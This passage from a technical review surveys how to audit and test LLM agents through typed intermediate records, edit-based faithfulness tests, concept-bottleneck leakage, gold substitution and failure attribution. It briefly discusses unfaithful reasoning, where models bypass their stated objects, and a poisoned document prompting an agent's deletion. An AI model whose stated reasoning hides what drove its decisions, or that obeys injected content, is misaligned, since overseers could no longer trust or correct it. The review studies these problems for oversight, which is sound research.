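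Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, make a broader case for linked records. In their example, a log records that a file was deleted, but not whether the user asked for the deletion or a poisoned document prompted it. They propose a graph that connects inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions, so that an auditor can trace an action back to its source. By their own judgment, their design is the only one of ten that fully addresses six audit questions, and they tested it on four attack scenarios. The graph's reasoning steps also come from the model, so they deserve the same caution as a self-reported reason.

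### Do people find more faults?

Typed records are useful to software, but a person who has to understand a single case may be better off with a good paragraph.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, compared ways of explaining an agent's run to people. Their system breaks the user's goal into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent behaved as if a requirement was settled, and whether the run contained evidence that it was, from the agent's own notes or from a tool. A requirement is "ungrounded" if the agent treated it as settled without evidence. An LLM proposes these entries, each with a pointer to the part of the log that supports it, and code checks the pointers and rejects entries that fail. A second LLM call turns the finished report into a short narrative.

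The human evaluation covered 89 narratives from 32 runs on 12 questions. Annotators gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the narratives written from the structured report, against 31% of those from an LLM that summarized the raw log. (Another table, which covers 23 of the 26 plain summaries, puts the second figure at 22%.) The same small model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, wrote all the explanations. An LLM judge was much more lenient than the annotators and approved 83% of the plain summaries, which is a reason for caution about having a model audit prose.

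The schema wasn't enough by itself. When Vineis and colleagues gave the same model the same schema and asked it to fill in the whole report in one call, the result matched a human-made reference on only 6% of requirements, compared with 82% for their pipeline. They scored strictly, counting any discrepancy in an entry as an error, but the gap is still large. Most of the improvement must have come from building the report in small steps and checking each pointer with code.

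This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite test typed records. The annotators rated the quality of prose that a model had written from a typed report. Nobody measured whether readers noticed more of the agent's mistakes or noticed them sooner. The structured reports were also produced from ordinary logs after the run had ended, so an agent may not need typed handoffs to get this benefit.

The case for typed handoffs in official guidance is also largely untested. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that structured handoffs provide "a hardpoint to attach logging and evaluation apparatus". The idea is that if every message between two agents has the same fields, developers can add a logger or an automatic check there once and use it for every case. They could still save free-text messages, but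 an automatic check would have no fixed fields to test.

The argument is sensible, but it rests on judgment and a worked example in which one agent asks another to book a flight and leaves out the departure airport. With free text, the booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a schema, it finds the airport field empty and asks. As with the shop's `Request`, this works only if the schema permits an empty value. Reid and colleagues also cite a finding that about a third of failures in multi-agent systems come from poor coordination, but this doesn't show how many of those failures schemas would prevent.

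No controlled test appears to have compared how quickly or how often people find faults in typed agent records versus prose. The nearest is *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which planted one error in each of 42 otherwise correct reasoning traces and asked participants to locate the error and say what kind it was. The traces came in six formats, but these were layouts for a model's reasoning on a puzzle or question, not records passed between the stages of an agent.

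*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models inspecting their own reasoning locate mistakes more accurately when it is written in separate steps than when it is continuous text. However, a consensus of LLM judges determined the reference location of each mistake, and the steps had no declared fields.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could take 200 refund cases, plant known faults in half of them, and have one group of reviewers work from typed records and another from prose written by the same stages. Reid and colleagues recommend suitable measures for testing a review process, including how accurately reviewers reconstruct what happened, how long they take and which handoffs they miss. Some of the planted faults should depend on facts the schema has no field for, such as the customer's earlier phone call. Reviewers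 with only the typed records would have little chance of finding these faults, so omitting them would bias the result toward typed records.

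## Does the typed object actually determine the decision?

An inspector can do more with an object if editing it changes what the agent does. Suppose the shop has the agent assess each claim before deciding it, using this schema:

```
Assessment { reason: damaged | wrong_item | changed_mind | other,
             within_window: true | false,
             evidence: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 }
```

The `evidence` field rates how well the customer has documented the problem. For the late blender claim, the model writes `damaged`, sets `within_window` to `false` and `evidence` to 4, and the agent denies the refund. A staff member then finds the customer's call in the phone log, changes `within_window` to `true` and reruns the rest of the agent. If the agent denies the refund again, something other than the assessment is probably determining the decision.

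`Assessment` is meant to be a mediator, an intermediate object through which the input affects the final decision. Intervention faithfulness is the degree to which the decision changes as it should when someone edits the mediator. Faithfulness depends heavily on what other information the deciding step receives.

### Three designs

In a one-call design, the model reads the customer's message and writes the assessment and the decision in a single reply. In an object-plus-input design, a second call receives both the assessment and the original message, then makes the decision. In an object-only design, either a second call or a rule in ordinary code makes the decision from the assessment alone.

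```
One call:           message → assessment, then decision (message still visible)
Object plus input:  message → assessment → decision
                    message → decision
Object only:        message → assessment → decision
```

In the object-only design, the message can affect the decision only through the object. In the one-call and object-plus-input designs, the message can also affect the decision directly. A polite message might win an approval that the assessment doesn't support. The model might also settle on a denial while reading the message and then choose field values to match.

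The finished record looks the same either way. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point about written reasoning: a consistent chain of steps can't show whether the model worked through them or explained its answer afterward. That work defines perfect step-by-step reasoning as an answer that depends only on the written step, whatever the original prompt was. An object-only design imposes the same condition from outside:

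```
P(decision | assessment, message) = P(decision | assessment)
```

Two customers with the same assessment then get the same decision if code makes it, or the same probability of each decision if a model makes it. The condition fails if the deciding stage can use a tool to look up the original message or shares a conversation history with the earlier stage.

An intermediate object can determine the decision without having a schema. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write its reasoning in free text, then removed the question and had the model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Across five sets of questions, it scored about 3.6 points lower on average than a version that could still see the question. It lost 13 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU but gained slightly on two other sets.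 Corrupting the reasoning also hurt predictions more in the model that couldn't see the question. So hiding the input makes the decision depend on the intermediate text, whereas a schema limits what that text can contain.

Even an object-only design doesn't explain how the model filled in the fields. If the model writes `evidence: 2`, the shop can work out how that value affected the decision, but not whether the model chose it because of a missing photograph or the customer's spelling. *Logic-LM* (2023) has the same limit. An LLM translates a logic problem into a symbolic language and a solver computes the answer, so the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful only if the translation is correct. *Logic-of-Thought* (2025) applied a similar method to puzzles such as Sudoku, and in every failure it examined, the model had misread the starting position. *HyperLogic* (2026), a logic benchmark,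 combined translations by two models with several audits and expert review, and still warns that shared misreadings may remain.

### How much an object can carry

`Assessment` allows few distinct objects, so it can carry little information. The amount can be calculated in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

```
Assessment:       4 × 2 × 5 = 40 possible objects
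                  log2(40) ≈ 5.3 bits

200 free tokens:  vocabulary of 50,000
                  200 × log2(50,000) ≈ 3,100 bits
```

The second figure is an upper limit, because most strings of 200 tokens are gibberish. Even if sensible prose used only a tenth of that capacity, a paragraph could still carry nearly sixty times as much information as the object.

There are only 40 possible assessments, so the shop can write the right decision beside each one and test the deciding stage on all of them, which would be impossible if the assessments were paragraphs.

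Adding one free-text field, such as a 200-token explanation, reopens the channel. The first stage could write "the customer sounds honest, so approve", and a model in the next stage might well approve regardless of the other fields. The channel stays closed if the harness logs the explanation but never passes it to the deciding stage. Number fields can also carry a lot of information. An amount in cents up to $1,000 has about 100,000 possible values, or 16.6 bits, three times the capacity of `Assessment`.

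A narrow channel doesn't guarantee that the fields mean what their names suggest. Choosing among approve, deny and escalate takes only 1.6 bits, so `Assessment` can easily encode a decision the model has already made. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could similarly work out the answer first and hide it in the reasoning. They argue that their training discourages this, and they found that other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could use the same reasoning.

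### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predict the species from those concepts. A person should be able to correct a concept and get a better answer, just as the shop's staff should be able to correct `within_window`. However, a concept's value can carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage.

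*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on images of handwritten digits that left out every 4 and 5. One network learned to predict two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second network then tried to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two predictions. Since the true answer to both concepts was always no, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

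This happened because the first network passed on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Its probability that an image shows a 4 depends on how close the image comes to looking like one, so a 9 might score higher than a 0. The second network learned to use those differences. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as what the probabilities add once the yes-or-no values are known:

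```
leakage = H(answer | yes/no values) − H(answer | probabilities, yes/no values)

H = remaining uncertainty about the answer
```

Rounding the probabilities to yes or no removes most of the leakage. In a similar test with uninformative concepts, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding lowered accuracy to about 0.5, as expected when the concepts carry no information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues say in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) that leakage is impossible by definition if the concepts are binary and the two networks are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than they expected. Their finding fits the capacity calculation, since twenty yes-or-no fields allow about a million different objects.

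Leakage also makes edits unreliable. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts can't express, so the model may learn to encode spread in the value for the grade. If it does, a clinician who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training allows this because it only requires each component to predict its concept, and a component could meet that requirement while encoding the entire input.

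*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary. Concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model confined to them will be less accurate. Suitable training can keep a leaky model responsive to corrections. Some designs go further and give the final step direct access to the input, which makes them object-plus-input designs.

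The comparison with agents is limited because the second network in Mahinpei and colleagues' example learned from data how to exploit the leaked information. An LLM not trained on the shop's objects is unlikely to find a hidden meaning in the fourth decimal of a confidence score. The risk is probably greatest when developers train several stages together on the final result. Free-text fields, however, can leak information without such training, because any LLM can read them.

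A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four architectures scored almost zero only because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Editing the concepts tests more directly whether the model uses them.

### Editing the object and watching the decision

Researchers first ran such tests on chain of thought, the free-text reasoning a model writes before its answer. In two 2023 results cited by Viteri and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant cues in a prompt could bias a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues found that altering the reasoning might not affect the answer. These tests are hard to score on free text because it's often unclear how changing one sentence should change the answer.

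Somov and colleagues avoided this by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule computes the decision from the object, so that every edit has exactly one right result. One of their examples is a short program:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

The model has to work out `f(3)`. It first writes a trace of the variables, with `y = 4`, and then answers 8. The researchers change the trace to `y = 7`, place it at the start of the model's reply and have the model write only the final answer. The program and the call stay in the prompt. A model that relies on the trace should now answer 14.

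The researchers made two kinds of edit. If the model's own object was correct, they changed it so that it implied a different decision. If it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, a step that developers also use to find weak stages, under the name gold substitution. They then calculated two main figures:

```
F_ID     = share of cases where the decision follows from the model's own object
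F_Strong = share of cases where that holds and the new decision
           also follows from the edited object
gap      = F_ID − F_Strong
```

They tested 12 open-weight models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. The table averages their results over all 12 models.

| Benchmark | Object | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | 6–8 true-or-false rubric items | 0.63 | 0.46 | 18 |
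| AVeriTeC (checking claims) | 1–7 yes-or-no answers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 24 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | Trace of variable values | 0.46 | 0.23 | 24 |
| TabFact (checking statements against a table) | Query over the table | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 |

Somov and colleagues report a gap of about 18–23 points on the first three benchmarks, which matches the averages if you leave out the largest model. The gap on TabFact is small mainly because the models' decisions seldom followed from their own queries in the first place.

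The largest drop was on the code traces. Qwen3-235B's answers followed from its own traces in 74% of cases, but only 16% of cases also passed after the researchers edited the trace. An inspector who only checked that objects and decisions agreed would have rated this model the most faithful of the 12 on that benchmark.

The models also followed edits that spoiled a correct object more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. This is a problem for the shop, whose staff would mostly be making repairs. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the researchers could test repairs only on cases where the model had made a mistake, which are probably harder.

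### Difficulty or bypass?

The gap has two main explanations. The model may try to use the edited object but fail to compute the result correctly, for example by miscounting the items marked true. Or it may ignore the object and work out the decision from the original input.

To separate these, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applied the fixed rule. Each model copied its object into a tool call, and the tool's output became the decision. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and benchmark. Some small models still had trouble copying the chemistry rubric, with gaps of 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

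Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely computational". But the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from writing its own decision, so we would expect the gap to nearly disappear, as it did, whichever problem caused it.

The pattern across tasks is more helpful. On the chemistry rubric, the strongest models had gaps of only 6–13 points, as expected if the small models were struggling to add up the items. On the code traces, the gap grew with size in the Qwen family, from 13 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 58 at 235 billion. A model that can trace a whole program correctly should be able to double 7, so difficulty is a poor explanation for that gap. Bypass is more plausible, because a strong model can get the answer from the program itself. Somov and colleagues draw the same conclusion for that benchmark, although their general verdict is different.

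A cleaner test would delete the original input after editing the trace. If the model then followed the edited trace, it had failed earlier because it used the original input instead of the trace. If it still gave the wrong result, the calculation was too hard for it.

Some failures may also be reasonable, because the standard prompt doesn't mention that anyone might edit the object, so a model could treat the mismatch as an error. Somov and colleagues tried stronger instructions, the strongest being to treat the object as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". They describe the gains as limited, and results were mixed for the two 8-billion-parameter models they highlight. Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on claims.

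Some larger models responded much better. On claims, the strongest wording raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. With the same wording, Qwen3-235B's F_Strong stayed around 0.15 on the code traces. Telling a deciding stage that staff may have corrected the object is therefore worthwhile, but the shop couldn't rely on the instruction alone.

Training helped in some cases. Somov and colleagues used preference optimization to train models to favor answers that followed the edited object over answers that kept the original decision. Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry and from 0.30 to 0.37 on code. On claims, its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 while F_Strong fell from 0.31 to 0.29, so it got better at the task but not at following edits. Llama-3.1 8B improved by 1–3 points on three benchmarks. Its gain on code was larger,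 from 0.22 to 0.34, but results varied so much between training runs that the gain may be noise.

The size of these effects is also uncertain for other reasons. The researchers extracted objects and decisions from plain text by pattern matching, without an enforced schema, and formatting failures may account for some of the low scores. Under the strongest instructions, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on claims was 0.00. It's hard to be wrong every time with only two possible verdicts, so the parser probably failed to extract the answers. The baselines also differ within the paper, with Qwen-3 8B's gap on claims at 41 points in the main results and 63 in the tool experiment. The gap with the tool is close to zero, but it's unclear how much the tool reduced it.

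### Tests on reasoning models

Somov and colleagues also switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, so their results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering. Other researchers have begun to edit the reasoning of such models. In one intervention from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), for example, a different model writes the next step of a solution.

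*RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning and examines how the model responds. A model can count as faithful if it follows the flaw to a wrong answer or openly corrects it. It counts as unfaithful if it silently switches to the right answer.

That distinction matters for edited objects. In Somov and colleagues' example, `f(3)` is 8, so a model that answers 8 is right about the program and has only failed to follow the trace. The best reply might be that the trace gives 7 where it should give 4, but the test didn't allow comments. The shop could allow such a reply by letting the deciding stage return "conflict with the message" as a fourth action. Staff who had corrected an assessment would then at least see that the model had flagged a conflict.

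It isn't clear that larger models are more faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they are not, at least before special training. The training rewards a model when a second model can use its reasoning to predict its answer to a changed question, and larger models gained more from it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models within a family were more faithful overall, by a different measure. They identified internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, then removed those features to see how much less likely the answer became. A large causal effect was only 8% more likely than usual when the overlap in features was high. The largest of their five models had 9 billion parameters, so the finding is weak evidence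 about the strongest current models.

No results from an object-editing test on the leading models of late 2026 seem to be public, but a developer can run one. To edit an object within a single reply, the developer needs control over how the reply begins, which most closed models don't offer. An object passed between two calls is easy to edit with any model, because it is ordinary input to the second call. In a longer agent, the developer also has to rerun the later stages. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes doing this for reasoning steps, by replacing one step with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from that point.

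Developers can also change the original input. *Position* (2026) describes a test that alters the factors a model cites as decisive in its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes as expected from that reasoning. If the refund agent says it denied a request because it was late, the shop can make the delivery date two weeks later and see whether the agent approves the request.

### Adding a field

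Editing tests start from an object the model already writes, but developers also add fields, hoping the model will decide better if it first has to name the facts that matter. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, using agents that remember their users. Given stored notes and a new task, the model had to choose whether to use the notes, ignore them, update them with newer information, or ask the user.

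In an earlier set of 480 examples, a prompt with a structured state had seemed to help a lot. The researchers then found that a simple word-frequency classifier could predict the right policy 89.6% of the time. The prompt had also changed the instructions and definitions, among other things, so they could not attribute the gain to the state field.

They therefore built 160 new cases in 40 matched families. Within a family, the task stays the same and only the notes change, so that each of the four policies is right in one case. One family asks the model to choose a seat for Jordan's flight. In the version where the model should use the notes, an earlier and a later entry both record an aisle seat.

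The added field, `state`, had four possible values: active, stale or irrelevant, conflicting or superseded, and underspecified. These correspond one-to-one to the four policies. Each model answered every case three times under each prompt:

| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 44.0% | 54.8% |
| State definitions, no state field | 53.1% | 59.8% |
| State definitions and state field | 44.6% | 58.1% |
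| State field, with code choosing the policy | 45.0% | 56.9% |

Compared with asking for the policy alone, adding only the definitions raised accuracy by 9.2 points for Llama and 5.0 for GPT-OSS, both statistically significant gains. The prompt that also required the field gained 0.6 and 3.3 points, neither significant. Since both prompts contained the definitions, comparing them is a fairer test of the field itself. Accuracy was 8.5 points lower for Llama and 1.7 lower for GPT-OSS when the model had to write the field. Chen and colleagues caution that the definitions closely paraphrase the policies, so they may just have made the four options clearer.

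The field changed what the models chose, even where average accuracy barely changed. With the field, Llama correctly asked the user in 0.8% of the cases that called for a question, down from 15.0% without it, but it offset this loss by getting more of the "use" cases right. GPT-OSS got better at ignoring notes and worse at updating them. A team that added a field to its deciding stage could therefore see escalations almost disappear while overall accuracy stayed the same.

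In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues supplied the state themselves. With the correct state, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 52.7% for Llama and from 53.1% to 65.0% for GPT-OSS. With a wrong state, it fell to 37.5% and 50.0%, although the second drop was not significant. The supplied state influenced the decision but was far from determining it. The prompt didn't explain which state went with which policy, so some of the remaining errors may come from confusion about the labels.

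Code that maps states to policies would have scored 100% with the correct states. With the states the models wrote, it scored 45.0% and 56.9%, about the same as when the models chose the policies themselves. In this case the typed object fully determines the decision, and errors in the object make the decision wrong about half the time.

Somov and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy. With the tool, the average fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on tables, from 0.59 to 0.50 on claims and from 0.40 to 0.30 on code, and barely changed on chemistry. A model can still reach the right answer by bypassing a bad object, which a tool that works from the object can't do. If the shop lets code decide refunds from `Assessment`, staff corrections will reliably take effect, but so will every uncorrected mistake in `within_window`.

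## How can each stage be tested on its own?

To test stages separately before launch, the shop's staff write the correct `Request`, `Policy` and `Decision` for 200 past claims. A program then gives the deciding stage the reference `Request` and `Policy` and compares its output with the reference `Decision`:

```
for case in cases:
    output = decide(case.request, case.policy)
    for field in [action, amount, clause_id, within_window]:
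        record(case.id, field, output[field] == case.decision[field])
```

This gives a score for each field. If `clause_id` is right in 99% of cases and `within_window` in 91%, the developer should look at the date comparison first. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the program should run each case several times.

The reading and retrieving stages don't run in this test because the reference objects replace their outputs. The payment system also has to be replaced with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared responses, or a test of the last stage would send real money. The PayPal system that Daunis describes checks each pipeline for undefined variables and circular dependencies before running it, which catches some faults early.

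Stored outputs also reduce the number of model calls needed to retest after a change. The harness can save each object along with the input, prompt, model and schema that produced it. If a developer then changes only the deciding stage's prompt, the saved `Request` and `Policy` objects can be reused. Retesting 200 cases then takes 200 model calls instead of 600, assuming that ordinary code runs the last stage. If the developer changes the reading stage, that stage has to run again on every case, but only the cases in which a field of `Request` changes need to continue to the later stages. With prose outputs, nearly every case would have to continue, because two paragraphs with the same meaning rarely match word for word.

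*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), based on a year of running such systems in a large company, reports that swapping one model while keeping the others fixed "dramatically accelerated optimization". It gives no figure for the time saved.

### Which fields a program can check

| Field | How to compare it with the reference |
|---|---|
| `order_id`, `days_since_delivery`, `within_window` | Exact match |
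| `amount` | Match to within a cent |
| `reason`, `clause_id`, `action` | Exact match, or any value on a list of acceptable ones |
| A free-text explanation | Human or model judge |

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly when checking tool outputs, using exact matching for categories, a tolerance for numbers and a comparison of meaning for text. For an agent's plan, it uses an LLM judge with a rubric, because many different plans can be good.

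Even a field with fixed values may have several acceptable outputs. If the shop sent the wrong blender and its jug was also cracked, `damaged` and `wrong_item` are both reasonable, so the reference should allow either. Staff may accept `escalate` for any borderline claim, but then a stage that escalates everything will score well, so the shop should track the share of escalations separately. When there are too many good outputs to list, as with search queries, the developer can run the rest of the agent and check whether the final result is right.

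The references and the checking code can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines an agent benchmark that compares the final database with the one the reference actions would have produced, and also searches the agent's reply for certain strings. A correct reply in French could fail the string search, although the database comparison works in any language.

### Gold substitution

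A stage's score shows how often it makes mistakes but not how much they matter to the final result. Gold substitution measures this by replacing one stage's output with a correct one and running everything after it as usual. The numbers in this example are invented. The refund agent handles 100 claims and gets 70 right:

| Stage made perfect | Claims right | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | |
| First (reading the message) | 74 | 4 |
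| Second (retrieving the policy) | 88 | 18 |
| Third (deciding) | 76 | 6 |

A perfect substitute for the deciding stage should return the decision that follows from the `Request` and `Policy` it received, even if these are wrong. If it returned the right decision for every claim, the score would rise to 100, provided the last stage works, and the developer would learn nothing about the deciding stage. Likewise, a perfect retrieving stage returns the right clause for the `Request` it received.

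Retrieval is the obvious place to start, since better retrieval could add up to 18 points. Removing half of the harmful retrieval errors would gain about 9. If the six bad decisions are all wrong date comparisons, though, the shop might reasonably fix those first, because moving the comparisons into code would probably take less work. Improving the reading stage looks like a poor use of a month, even if its own score is low, because its errors may not affect the decision. For example, it may often confuse `other` with `changed_mind`, which the policy treats the same.

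The gain of 4 may also be noise, because rerunning an agent changes some results anyway. If four results changed at random, they would all change in the same direction one time in eight. The developer should rerun the agent with nothing replaced to see how much the score changes.

The three gains add up to 28, but there were 30 failures. Perhaps two of the claims contained errors in two stages, so that no single repair could rescue them. But stages can interact in other ways too. Take a claim made 26 days after delivery under a 30-day policy, which the agent should approve:

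| Days the reader writes | Window the retriever returns | Agent's decision | With only the reader fixed | With only the retriever fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| 29 | 28 | Deny | Approve | Approve |
| 10 | 14 | Approve | Deny | Approve |

In the first row, both stages need fixing, so neither gets any credit. In the second row, either repair is enough, so both get full credit for the same claim. In the third row, two errors cancel out, so fixing only the reader makes the agent worse. A total of 28 could include all three cases.

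The developer can separate these cases by making two stages perfect at the same time. *CAFE* (2026) is a framework for this kind of test that runs combinations of alternative components and estimates how much each component and each interaction contributes. With two versions of each stage, trying every combination takes 8 setups for three stages and 1,024 for ten.

The contributions of individual parts don't add up to the total gain in real systems either. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026) removed parts of a chip-design agent one at a time, which lowered its success rate by 10.3, 7.9, 3.6 and 3.1 points. These drops sum to about 25 points, yet the full agent beat the bare model by 56.8. When one part is missing, the others probably make up for some of the loss. The drops also overlap, because removing retrieval switched off the agent's self-exploration too.

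Researchers have used gold substitution to locate bottlenecks. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026) gave two agents the correct specification for each request, which ruled out retrieval as a cause of failure. The agents still completed only 26% and 36% of their runs (78 each), so most of the remaining failures came from how they built and sent their calls.

The result can also be less clear. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) inserted correct body-tracking data into agent-built pipelines because tracking was a weak stage, but the final stage still failed in every trial. This fits the first row of the table if another stage was also broken.

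*Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) gives a model the relevant facts, then adds the conclusions that follow from them, to find out whether the model has trouble recalling facts, reasoning from them or writing the answer. Each gain is measured from the previous result, so the gains sum to the total improvement, but the amount credited to each step depends on the order of the steps.

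### Scoring the stages of a finished run

Developers can also score stages from records of past runs. AgentAudit reads a JSON trace and gives ten scores, each out of 100, for areas such as planning, memory, tool selection and security. A separate module then identifies the stage responsible for a failure.

Nag and colleagues ran five models once each on nine tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the models tested, and it had the highest average score, 95.1, ahead of GPT-5 at 80.6. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the module that assigns blame, and some of AgentAudit's labels look wrong. For example, it labeled GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 5's runs on the trip-planning task "unsafe compliance", which is supposed to mean that the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. That task contained no attack, and the two models scored 91 and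 90 on it.

In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) built 15 checks for the inputs, prompts and outputs of individual model calls. They ran these checks on CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system, as it attempted 24 tasks with three models. Parsing problems, such as malformed JSON and missing fields, had caused about 38% of CUGA's task failures in production. Enforcing schemas should prevent most of these parsing problems.

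The checks were so sensitive that they often reported problems in well over half of the calls. Many were harmless because the models often corrected small deviations themselves. A developer would still have to work out which flagged problems had caused the failure.

Mulian and colleagues found 26 pairs of runs in which one model had solved a task and another had failed it. They judged that an LLM that saw both runs explained the failure better than one that saw only the failed run in 12 pairs, and about equally well in the other 14. In one pair, the LLM that saw only the failed run reported that the planner had produced no output. The LLM that saw both runs found that the planner had set out to check product reviews when the user had asked about replies to a question. Typed outputs should suit this kind of comparison because a program can list the fields that differ, although AgentFixer used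 gpt-4o to compare the runs.

The researchers then revised CUGA's prompts and tested it on 204 web tasks. With GPT-4o, it solved 10 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 1 that it had previously solved. The figures were 12 and 4 for Llama 4, and 8 and 2 for Mistral Medium. The researchers didn't compare these results with those from prompts revised without AgentFixer, so the diagnosis may account for only part of the improvement.

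Search agents are harder to score because they work in a loop. In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) treated each round of the loop as a unit. They ran 16 models on 100 web-search tasks and saved the written reasoning, tool call and result from every round. An LLM first checked each part of the final answer against the web pages the agent had cited, so nobody had to write reference answers. Two LLM judges then flagged rounds that seemed to contain a problem and linked them to the parts of the answer that were wrong. An arbiter settled disagreements between the judges.

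The judges flagged 6,545 of the 14,734 rounds they could assess. Human reviewers agreed with 94.5% of a sample of verdicts on the answers, and confirmed 311 of 317 links between rounds and wrong answers. But to confirm a link, a reviewer only had to find the same specific detail, such as a price or a web address, in both the round and the wrong answer. In a separate audit, reviewers looked for rounds in which the agent had committed to an error and marked none, whereas the judges had flagged 349. Liu and colleagues say the links don't show where an error began. A developer can use them to decide which rounds to read, but 1,145 of the 3,374 wrong answer parts had no link.

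### Finding the failing step automatically

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This is the same idea as gold substitution, except that the experts judged the effect of a correction by reading the log.

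Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15–30% of them. LLM judges did much worse, with best accuracies of 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Later methods are more accurate. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first narrows the trace to a set of candidate steps, which raised the best existing method's accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure by 8.1 points, to 50.0%. The same method identified the responsible agent 72.3% of the time.

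The experiments don't show whether structured traces caused such progress, because other things changed at the same time. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to claiming that structure helps. Its tool, AgentScope, turns a log into a graph in which each step has fields such as purpose, reasoning and action. Separate LLM checks look for ten kinds of failure, and a final call picks the most important one. On 303 runs with planted failures, AgentScope found the right step 28–35% of the time, compared with 1–18% for two simpler methods that read the raw log.

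Some of this gap probably comes from the test, because Bi and colleagues planted the same ten kinds of failure that AgentScope checks for. The list of failures alone can't explain the gap, since a single LLM call with the list in its prompt found the right step less than 4% of the time. The extra LLM calls might explain it, as AgentScope made 242 on one long trace. None of the main comparisons runs the same checks on the unstructured log. On the part of Who&When with automatically generated agents, with GPT-5.1 and no reference solution, AgentScope and the better of the simple methods both scored 25.4%.

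In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether complete traces help locate faults, using 220 failures from three agent systems. Given only the agents' outputs, their main method found the step responsible for the failure 17% of the time and the responsible agent 54% of the time. Adding the inputs and information about the system raised these figures to 30% and 66%. All the traces were in JSON, so the improvement came from the added information. The shop should therefore save what each stage received along with what it returned.

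In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which fields matter by showing five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the same 312 generated runs with different fields hidden. In 216 of the runs, one step chose a reference to the wrong record, and the later steps worked correctly on that record until a final check failed.

When the models could see everything, they found the faulty step in 34–97% of cases. When they could see only the fields that fit two common standards for monitoring software, they still detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They almost always blamed the step where the damage became visible. Hiding only which reference each step had selected reduced accuracy to zero.

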